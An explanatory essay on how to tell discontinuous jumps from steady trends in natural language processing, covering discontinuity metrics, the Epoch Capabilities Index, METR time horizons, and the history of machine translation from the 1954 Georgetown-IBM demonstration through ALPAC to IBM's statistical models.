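# Step changes in natural language processing, and whether recent language models are jumps or steady progress

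## How to tell a jump from a trend

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to analyse, translate or produce human language. Its first well-known public demonstration, in 1954, was of machine translation, and its early programs followed rules that linguists and engineers wrote by hand. From the late 1980s researchers turned to statistical programs that counted patterns in large collections of text. In the 2010s the dominant method became neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions, later billions, of internal numbers until their output fits the training examples. By the end of that decade the standard approach was pretraining, in which a developer trains one network to predict large amounts of general text before adapting it to specific tasks. The most recent systems, including the current versions of ChatGPT and Claude, are reasoning models, which learn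 through trial and reward to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

People often believe both that natural language processing advances by occasional leaps, with long stretches of incremental work between them, and that its progress has recently sped up. Evidence for one claim need not support the other, because a field can leap and then return to its old pace, or speed up without any single leap.

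Whether an advance was incremental or discontinuous depends on the measure and threshold chosen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that in 1858 the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, while the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. That was a huge jump for short messages, but ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project by the small research group AI Impacts that Grace's article summarises, puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy by weight, but finds no clear progress in explosive power relative to cost.

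Language technology offers just as much choice. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far, and so can produce text by picking one word after another. A long-established way to grade one is perplexity. The tester takes a text the program has not seen, notes the probability it gave to each word that really came next, and combines them:

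perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i, given the words before it) )

where N is the number of words. A perplexity of 20 means the program was, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better. Perplexity is cheap and precise, but hardly anyone wants a program for its perplexity. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, comes closer to what people do want, and has a different defect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that a bad model and a dreadful one can both score 0 per cent, and a good model and a superb one can both score 100. Only models in the middle range can be told apart, and they do not stay there long. Epoch puts the time from a benchmark's appearance to its saturation, the point where the best systems score too high for the test to separate them, at one to three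 years.

### Level shifts, slope changes and bursts

Suppose researchers grade translation programs on a 100-point test, and the best score rose by one point a year, from 30 in 2000 to 40 in 2010. Nobody beats 40 in 2011. Here are three things that might happen next.

| Year | Old trend continues | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2012 | 42 | 57 | 46 |
| 2014 | 44 | 59 | 52 |
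| 2017 | 47 | 62 | 61 |
| 2018 | 48 | 63 | 64 |
| 2020 | 50 | 65 | 70 |

In the level shift, one program scores 57 in 2012, and the field then goes back to gaining a point a year. In the slope change, no program stands out, but the yearly gain rises from one point to three. A journalist in 2012 would surely have written about the program that scored 57, but by 2018 the field with the slope change is ahead, and the gap keeps growing.

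Jumps and changes of pace often occur together. AI Impacts found that when a new ceramic superconductor appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconduction jumped by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Grace noticed a sharp change of pace in 15 of the trends the project covered, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is some reason to expect faster progress afterward.

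A burst of releases is neither a level shift nor a slope change. If twelve companies launch translators in the spring of 2012 and the best of them scores 42, the launches get a lot of press, but the record is still on the old trend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives an extreme example in which every other laboratory gives up and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, releases a far stronger model on 1 January 2027 after holding it back. An observer who measured progress by counting places in the ranking would see a single step. If Anthropic had instead reached the same model through a hundred small upgrades over the preceding months, that observer would see the greatest burst in the history of AI.

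A sudden improvement can come from a new idea or from spending much more on an old one, and people can confuse the two. By Grace's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, though it also relied on newly discovered physics. For language models, the usual concern is computing power. A model trained with ten times the computing power of its predecessor may look like a breakthrough on a chart of performance against date, but fall on the existing trend line on a chart of performance against computing power. Both charts are legitimate, but only a departure from the trend on the second is evidence that the method itself improved suddenly.

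### Counting the years gained at once

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. Researchers choose a metric and collect its successive records. At each new record, they decide what the trend had been up to that point, normally a straight line or an exponential, and work out its yearly rate. Dividing the gain since the last record by that rate gives the number of years the old trend would have needed. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives how many years ahead of the trend the new record came.

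In the hypothetical translation test, the 2012 program scored 17 points above the 2010 record. At the earlier rate of one point a year, that gain would have taken 17 years. It took two, so the discontinuity is 15 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

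Because of the subtraction, a record that stands still for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once has a discontinuity of zero. The method also barely registers changes in slope. In the last column of the table, the score of 46 in 2012 represents six years' progress in two years, which puts it only four years ahead. After two fast points in a row, AI Impacts treats the faster pace as the new trend. When jet-propelled cars arrived, land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164, yet there was no ten-year discontinuity against a straight line through the whole series. The method can therefore test the claim about leaps, but testing the claim about pace requires comparing slopes.

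The apparent size of a jump also depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace reports that it was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, using the Royal Navy's largest ships as a proxy for all ships. But the growth in those naval records was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

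Grace's article covers 37 technological trends (the project's main page gives the number as 38). Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, meaning a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working Atlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. Another five events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by ten years or more, but the earlier data were too sparse or too noisy for Grace to find them remarkable. About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These discontinuities occurred on average about once per thousand years of trend and accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the data. Two of the trends concerned AI, the strength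 of chess programs and the accuracy of programs that label photographs, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years.

The AI Impacts sample is biased towards jumps because the researchers went looking for them. They asked friends and online forums for technologies that had advanced suddenly, offered a bounty for more, and searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore calls its 32 per cent figure something like an upper bound for trends in general. A list compiled without suddenness in mind would give a fairer sample. Of fifty technologies on Wikipedia's list for the history of technology, about a dozen show a big discontinuity on a quick reading, and perhaps five would pass a stricter test like the one AI Impacts used. That estimate rests on one reader's impressions, formed largely from encyclopaedia articles, so it only weakly suggests that large jumps are uncommon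 but not extremely rare.

A more important problem for AI is that the method measures a jump in years of earlier progress, so the faster a field was already moving, the bigger a jump has to be to register. If scores on the invented test had been rising by five points a year, the same 17-point leap would have equalled 3.4 years of progress, or 1.4 after subtracting the two years that passed. The test's maximum score also limits how large a jump can be. From a score of 40, at one point a year, even a perfect translator would equal only 60 years of progress, so no program could produce a "century" jump on that test.

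### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since single benchmarks fill up so quickly, a long trend needs some way of joining them together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving each model one score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind paid for and contributed to. They borrow from the statistics of school examinations and assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

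score = σ( α × (C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, which is how steeply its scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α at 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores about 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores about 27 per cent. Examination statisticians normally give each question its own difficulty and discrimination. Ho and colleagues give each benchmark a single pair of values, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

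A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. The paper used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided their tests are linked by other models that took more than one. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fix them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch's public version of the scale puts them at about 126 and 150, but because the zero point is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is a fifth better.

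The formula also helps to roughly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. Ho and colleagues add a second equation, C = k × log F + b, in which F is the amount of computation used in training and b represents the quality of the methods. Their central value for k is 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units of ability. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so a developer who only multiplied training computation by ten could jump about eight months ahead. The estimate of k comes from only three families of models, all from Meta, and it varies enough between them that the jump could be anywhere from six to ten months.

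The ECI inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and seldom resemble ordinary work. It also combines different abilities into one number. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images than their overall scores imply. Ho and colleagues built a detector for changes in slope, which would indicate a change in the pace of progress, and tested it on artificial data. Under realistic conditions, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38 per cent of trials that contained none, so a bend in the index is a reason to look for other evidence.

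### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds at most (picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program takes three seconds), and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, for a total of 2,529 hours, and the researchers averaged the times of the successful attempts. They estimated the times for the 21 tasks that had no human times.

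Each model then tried each task about eight times. The researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve:

probability of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are estimated from the data. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The steepness β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a typical value of about 0.6, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed 65 per cent of the time at one hour and 35 per cent at four hours, and would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80 per cent horizons are four to six times shorter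 than 50 per cent horizons. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50 per cent horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days.

METR corrects common misreadings of time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results. Models are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks around the length of its horizon, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so the horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. The human in the comparison is a newcomer to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on some of METR's own repair jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Horizons may differ by orders of magnitude in other kinds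 of work, and in some the method does not work because the length of a task barely predicts whether a model will succeed. Since May 2026, METR has also warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* criticises the estimates for individual models, arguing that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. In March 2025 the best horizon on the chart was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet that model had succeeded at nearly 60 per cent of the tasks of one to two hours, and its failure at every task between two and four hours lowered the whole curve. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison between two neighbouring models, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend. Kwa and colleagues observe that an unlucky choice of tasks moves all the models' horizons up or down together, so they trust the slope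 more than any single point.

At these rates, the AI Impacts thresholds are too high to be of much use for AI. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, progress runs at 0.55 units a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would take a leap of more than 5 units. The whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1. On METR's scale, ten years of progress is nearly 18 doublings, which would carry a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 200,000 hours, or a century of full-time work for one person. A hundred years of progress would multiply the horizon by a number with more than 50 digits. It is therefore almost guaranteed that no language model will count as "discontinuous" by the old standard. For language models, the departures from trend worth debating are those of several months, or a year or two.

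### Whether the scales have real intervals

Lewis raises an objection that more data would not resolve. To say that one advance was bigger than another, or that progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He argues that no measure of general AI capability has this property. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better it is.

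The S-curve determines the size of the gaps between ECI scores. With the slope at 1, the formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 per cent as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 73. This is an assumption, and the results hardly test it, since, as Lewis notes, a straight line with its ends cut off fits the scores as well as the S-curve does. Without the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, the ECI can only rank the models.

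Lewis argues that steady improvement by a model will appear as exponential growth in its time horizon, even though hours are real units, because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. On METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. On his account, the nearly straight ECI chart and the steeply rising horizon chart show the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues' own comparison fits this, since their ability scores closely track the logarithm of the horizon. Reading the hours literally also leads to the odd conclusion that the minor upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 719, was a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

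Lewis is also wary of treating the ECI and METR's time horizon as independent evidence. Both bend upwards in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. But in those years test designers were also adding benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that separate models more sharply than the older ones did, and METR's chart moves from very short tasks to longer ones at about the same stage. These changes in measurement could produce both bends even if progress were steady. Lewis admits that his evidence for this is far from conclusive, but the possibility makes the agreement between the two scales weaker support for a real acceleration than it first seems.

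AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, which gets around the lack of a natural unit, but the result still depends on the choice of axis. The two Claude models came out about ten weeks apart. If the number of minutes doubles every 207 days, the rise from 293 to 719 minutes puts the newer model a little over six months ahead of schedule. If the trend is instead a straight line in minutes, from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the same rise puts it nearly ten years ahead. AI Impacts would choose the smaller figure because it treats curves that bend upwards as exponential, which is sensible but still a judgment about the axis.

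## Early machine translation and the loss of its funding, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, government officials and journalists. We can't measure this jump with the AI Impacts method, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. Nobody had run a translation program on a computer before 1954, and Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes the earlier work as theory, paper exercises and simulations with punched cards.

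The demonstration was the idea of Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute and had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He was sceptical of machine translation when he went to the field's first conference in 1952, but he changed his mind there and decided a small working experiment would do more good than further theory. IBM supplied its new 701 computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, worked out the rules.

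### Six rules and 250 words

Garvin's dictionary had 250 entries, some for whole Russian words and others for stems or endings. Each entry had at most two English translations and numerical tags that determined which of six rules the program applied. The rules could swap neighbouring words, choose between two translations, or leave a word out, usually depending on the tags on a neighbouring entry.

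One of the sentences came out as "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The Russian for "of angle" is *ugla*, which the program handled in three steps:

1. It found the stem *ugl-*, which had two translations, "coal" and "angle", and the tag 121.
2. Tag 121 was an instruction to check the next entry, and to take the first translation if that entry had the tag 221 or the second if it had 222. The next entry was the ending *-a*, which had 222, so the program chose "angle".
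3. The ending also had the tag 131, an instruction to check the previous entry for the tag 23. There was no 23, so the program translated the ending as "of" and put it in front of the noun.

The word's ending was enough to settle the choice, because "of coal" in Russian is *uglya*. The program did not use the fact that the sentence was about geometry.

Dostert and Garvin picked the sentences, and the dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". About a dozen were on general subjects, and newspapers liked to print those. None was a question, a negative or a compound sentence, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", which makes them hard for a program to insert, so Garvin chose sentences that needed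 very few of them.

The demonstration was still genuine, because the program did produce the English from its rules and dictionary. Hutchins thinks that with a larger dictionary it could have translated many other chemistry sentences if they followed the same patterns. He is more critical of the general sentences, whose dictionary entries and tags Garvin had designed for the demonstration.

IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success". In it Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" (1957 to 1959), electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He thought scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported Dostert's estimate as 100 rules for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special-purpose translating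 machine within three to five years. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page article in the *New York Times*, said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages the device could handle.

Dostert qualified his claims by calling the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and warning that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he regarded the feasibility of electronic translation as "definitely established", and sixty sentences that he chose himself could not establish that for Russian in general. The audience would have learned far more about the program's general ability if someone else had written even twenty of them.

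### Why the method did not extend

The demonstration succeeded in raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's, funded research at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation, with about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. Research groups started elsewhere in the United States, in Europe and in the Soviet Union. At Georgetown, a team of more than twenty people spent a few months studying the 1954 tags and then abandoned them.

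However, the tags recorded what particular sentences needed and were not based on a general grammar. The verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, can mean "appears", "constitutes" or simply "is". Garvin gave it the first two translations and used the tag on the preceding word to choose between them. The tag on "Vladimir" selected "appears", which gave the correct "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the tag that selected "constitutes" was on "compounds", because that word came just before the verb, even though the subject is "science".

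If Garvin had then added the Russian for "director" and tried "Vladimir is the director", the tag on "Vladimir" would have produced something like "Vladimir appears director". Changing the tag to select the verb's other translation would have turned "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" into "Vladimir constitutes for work late in the morning". A third translation of the verb would have required a new tag and a new rule, which Garvin would have had to check against every other word that could precede the verb.

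This kind of checking grows much faster than the system. Six rules form 15 pairs that might interfere, while Dostert's hundred rules form 4,950. A dictionary of 250 entries allows 62,500 ordered pairs of neighbours, and one of 20,000 entries allows 400 million. Most of those pairs would never occur in a real sentence, and most of the rest would cause no trouble. But a linguist could not tell in advance from the tags which ones would, and any rule that depended on words beyond the next one would add more combinations.

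A linguist can reduce the number of interactions by writing rules about categories, since a single rule about nouns covers all nouns. A Soviet group in Moscow did this in an English-to-Russian translation system that was ready to demonstrate by 1956. The system had a small vocabulary of 952 English words, but the group labelled each word by part of speech. Hutchins credits this labelling with making the system easy to extend to new subjects. So the failure of Garvin's tags did not show that all handwritten rules would fail. But grammatical rules cannot resolve some ambiguities.

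### The box in the pen

In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave Yehoshua Bar-Hillel the first research post in machine translation. By the end of the decade he was the best-known critic of the field's main goal, translation that was both fully automatic and as good as a qualified human's. The example that people remember comes from Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Little John is looking for his toy box, and at last he finds it:

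> The box was in the pen.

In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," the word "pen" could mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. The box is a toy box, and English readers choose the enclosure because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but Bar-Hillel argued that the rule would be useless for the next example.

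One response was that the program should look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field, had argued that a reader who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could always work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel accepted this for intelligent readers, who can use their own knowledge, but saw no reason to think it held for computers. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The same words surround "pen" in both sentences, so a program that only checks which words are nearby will give it the same meaning in both and get one wrong.

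Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary. He also argued that the facts people know are, in a sense, infinite. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

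I don't think the point about infinity matters much, because nobody has to store all those facts. A person infers them when they are needed, and Bar-Hillel grants that a machine might do the same. His remaining argument is that in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time. That supports his claim about the foreseeable future, but not his stronger claim that no "imaginable" program could interpret the sentence. He also assumed that somebody would have to supply the knowledge, whereas later statistical programs learned from large collections of text.

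Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he estimated that in an average twenty-word sentence of Russian scientific writing, the available methods still left at least five or six words with several possible translations. He also warned that a program might cut the possible versions of a sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and its makers might wrongly think the job almost finished. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and a few per cent to remain out of reach.

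He recommended combining a machine with a human editor instead of waiting for full automation. By the mid-1960s the US Air Force was running such a service, so its cost and quality could be compared with those of ordinary translation.

### The ALPAC review

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been paying for most of this research. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), gives two possible reasons for supporting such research. The work could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The committee decided that much of the funding had been given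 for the second, practical reason, so it judged machine translation by that standard.

The committee found little need for machine translation. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on all translation, and its agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related research.

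Machine translation was not cheap either. At the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, machine translation with human editing cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for staff translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. These figures are not strictly comparable, because English usually needs more words than Russian, which somewhat narrows the gap between the $36 and the $16, and because the $36 leaves out overheads and equipment. The Air Force service took 109 days to process an average document, mostly because of editing, production and queues between the stages. The Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

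ALPAC compared translation quality using tests by the American Institutes for Research, in which people read the same Russian documents in different translations. The table shows how much worse readers did with the Air Force's output than with human translation.

| Subject and version | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed | Loss of comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
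| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

These losses are moderate, and the unedited output was far from gibberish, but a buyer could get a better translation from a human for less money. Editing also improved comprehension surprisingly little in the earth sciences.

Georgetown's own project had done no better. In 1962, after eight years of work, it tried to produce useful translations but had to rely on human editors. The edited translations took longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Garvin, who had since joined Bunker-Ramo, told the committee that he would not advise his employer to set up a machine translation service.

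ALPAC also printed samples of four systems' translations of a Russian article about space biology. The system descended from Georgetown's turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets" and left many Russian words untranslated. The committee set eleven sentences from the 1954 experiment beside these samples and remarked that the earlier work was more readable. Hutchins rightly objects to this comparison. ALPAC did call the older text "simple, or selected", but it still judged translations of ordinary scientific prose against sentences chosen for a demonstration. Like the enthusiasts of 1954, it treated those sentences as a measure of general ability, but this time the mistake made later progress look like decline.

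ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on better ways to evaluate translations, faster human translation, and aids such as specialised glossaries. It had some evidence that the aids worked. In a trial at a German military translation agency, translators with ordinary reference books took on average 66 per cent longer than those with a computer-made glossary of the terms in their text.

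ALPAC judged machine translation by its short-term usefulness, as critics complain and the committee itself acknowledged. The critics are mostly wrong, however, that it ignored machine translation's value as research. ALPAC credited machine translation with important contributions to linguistics and recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. Officials at the Academy feared that the report, read alone, might end that support too, so they asked Pierce for a separate statement. He proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for research at four or five centres.

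The distinction between translation and linguistics may have mattered less to a funding agency than to the committee. Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded research on language processing at the time was full-scale machine translation, so cutting that meant cutting most of the field. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, blames the report for the "virtual elimination" of government support for machine translation research. Work did not stop everywhere at once, and the translation company Pangeanic mentions a project at Wayne State University that continued.

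Troike also thought ALPAC had undervalued what the machines could already do. Scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had chosen machine translation over human translation when offered both. Their choice is compatible with the reading tests, since a specialist may well prefer a clumsy translation right away to a good one a month later. Even so, Troike called the cut "timely", because the existing programs had largely exhausted what was possible at the time.

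### Lighthill, expert systems and the "AI winter"

The rest of artificial intelligence went through similar disappointments. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The Council then withdrew support from AI research at all but a few British universities.

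In the early 1980s companies began to invest heavily in expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. Some were valuable. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check and complete customers' orders, and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies mistakenly expected the same success in jobs where the knowledge was harder to write down or changed more often. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, researchers who remembered the cuts of the 1970s warned of an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest after inflated expectations. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, partly because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Many companies also gave up on the programs, which were expensive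 to maintain and failed on cases their developers had not foreseen.

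## The turn to statistics, 1988 to 2012

Expert systems cost so much to maintain because people had to write and repair every rule. In 1988 a group at IBM that had been working on speech recognition proposed a translation program that would need almost no handwritten rules. It would use a large collection of existing translations to estimate how likely one sentence was to be the translation of another. The group presented the proposal at a conference in Budapest (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*) and reported its first results in a journal two years later (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990, *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*).

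Weaver had already suggested using statistics in his 1949 memorandum, but researchers soon dropped the approach on theoretical grounds. The IBM group thought the real obstacles had been slow computers and a shortage of text that computers could read. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. Suitable text was also available, because Canadian law requires parliament to keep its proceedings, called Hansards, in both English and French. The group obtained about 100 million words of the English version with the matching French, and extracted about three million pairs of sentences.

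### The noisy channel

The group borrowed its method from the theory of communication. To translate a French sentence f, the program pretends that f began as an English sentence e, which a noisy line then garbled into French. It has to find the English sentence that was most probably sent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of e given f is P(e) × P(f given e) / P(f). Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it:

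best translation = the e that maximises P(e) × P(f given e)

The first factor, P(e), comes from a language model, which needs only English text. In the 1990 experiments, the probability of each word depended only on the word before it, and the group estimated it by counting pairs of neighbouring words. The second factor, P(f given e), comes from a translation model, which needs pairs of translated sentences. This split helps because the translation model doesn't have to handle grammar and word order well, since the language model corrects them.

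For example, the French word *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Suppose the program has to translate *Le président Lincoln était un bon avocat*, and is down to two candidates, "President Lincoln was a good lawyer" and "President Lincoln was a good avocado". They differ only in the last word, so everything else cancels out. With some invented but plausible probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

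| Last word | Probability after "good" | Probability that it becomes *avocat* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 0.0004 | 0.6 | 0.00024 |
| avocado | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 |

The translation model gives "avocado" the higher probability, because French has several words for kinds of lawyer and only one common word for the fruit. But "good lawyer" is forty times as likely in English as "good avocado", so "lawyer" is about 27 times as likely overall. In 1954 Garvin settled a similar choice, between "coal" and "angle", with a tag he wrote for the purpose, whereas the statistical method needs nothing written specifically for *avocat*. However, a program that uses only the previous word would also choose "lawyer", wrongly, in a recipe.

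### Learning a dictionary from parliament

Estimating the translation probabilities would be easy if someone had labeled which English word produced each French word. Without these labels, the program starts with uninformed estimates and repeatedly refines them.

Suppose the whole collection consists of two pairs, "the dog" with *le chien* and "the cat" with *le chat*. In a simplified version of the method, the first pass goes as follows:

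1. The program splits each French word equally between the two English words it appears with. "The" therefore receives two halves of *le*, half of *chien* and half of *chat*.
2. It turns these totals into probabilities. "The" now becomes *le* 50 per cent of the time and each of the other words 25 per cent of the time. "Dog" becomes *le* or *chien* with equal probability.

On the second pass, *chien* is twice as probable as a translation of "dog" (50 per cent) as of "the" (25 per cent), so the program assigns two-thirds of it to "dog". This raises the probability that "the" becomes *le* to 60 per cent and the probability that "dog" becomes *chien* to 57 per cent. Further passes push both towards certainty, although the program began with no dictionary.

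The real model also estimated how many French words each English word produces and where in the sentence they go. From 40,000 pairs of sentences, it correctly estimated that "not" usually produces two French words, *ne* and *pas*. It also gave "hear" a 99.2 per cent probability of translating as *bravo*, which was right for the Hansards but would be wrong almost anywhere else. English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to approve of a speech, and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!".

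To test translation, the group limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words and gave the program 73 new French sentences from the Hansards. It reproduced the official translation exactly for four of them. Brown and colleagues judged 35 of the translations (48 per cent) reasonable, but 13 of these differed in meaning from the official version. Another 27 were ungrammatical. One member of the group corrected the output with 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch. The group counted this as a saving of about 60 per cent, which is generous because it leaves out the time an editor spends reading and thinking.

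One weakness was that the model could derive several French words from one English word, but not one French word from several English words. For "to go", it produced *aller* from "go" and had to treat "to" as producing nothing. The researchers planned to look for groups of words that function as a unit. Phrase-based translation, which became the usual statistical method in the 2000s, does something similar by learning translations for short runs of words. A program can then reuse a whole expression with its words already in the right order.

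### Candide against the commercial systems

By 1993 IBM had developed its method into five models of increasing complexity, which *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues) describes in full. The repeated guessing can settle on a poor set of probabilities. The simplest model reliably reaches its best solution, so the group trained it first and used the results as the starting point for the next. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that IBM's translation system, Candide, learned this way from 2.2 million pairs of sentences. The computation took about 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on fifteen workstations.

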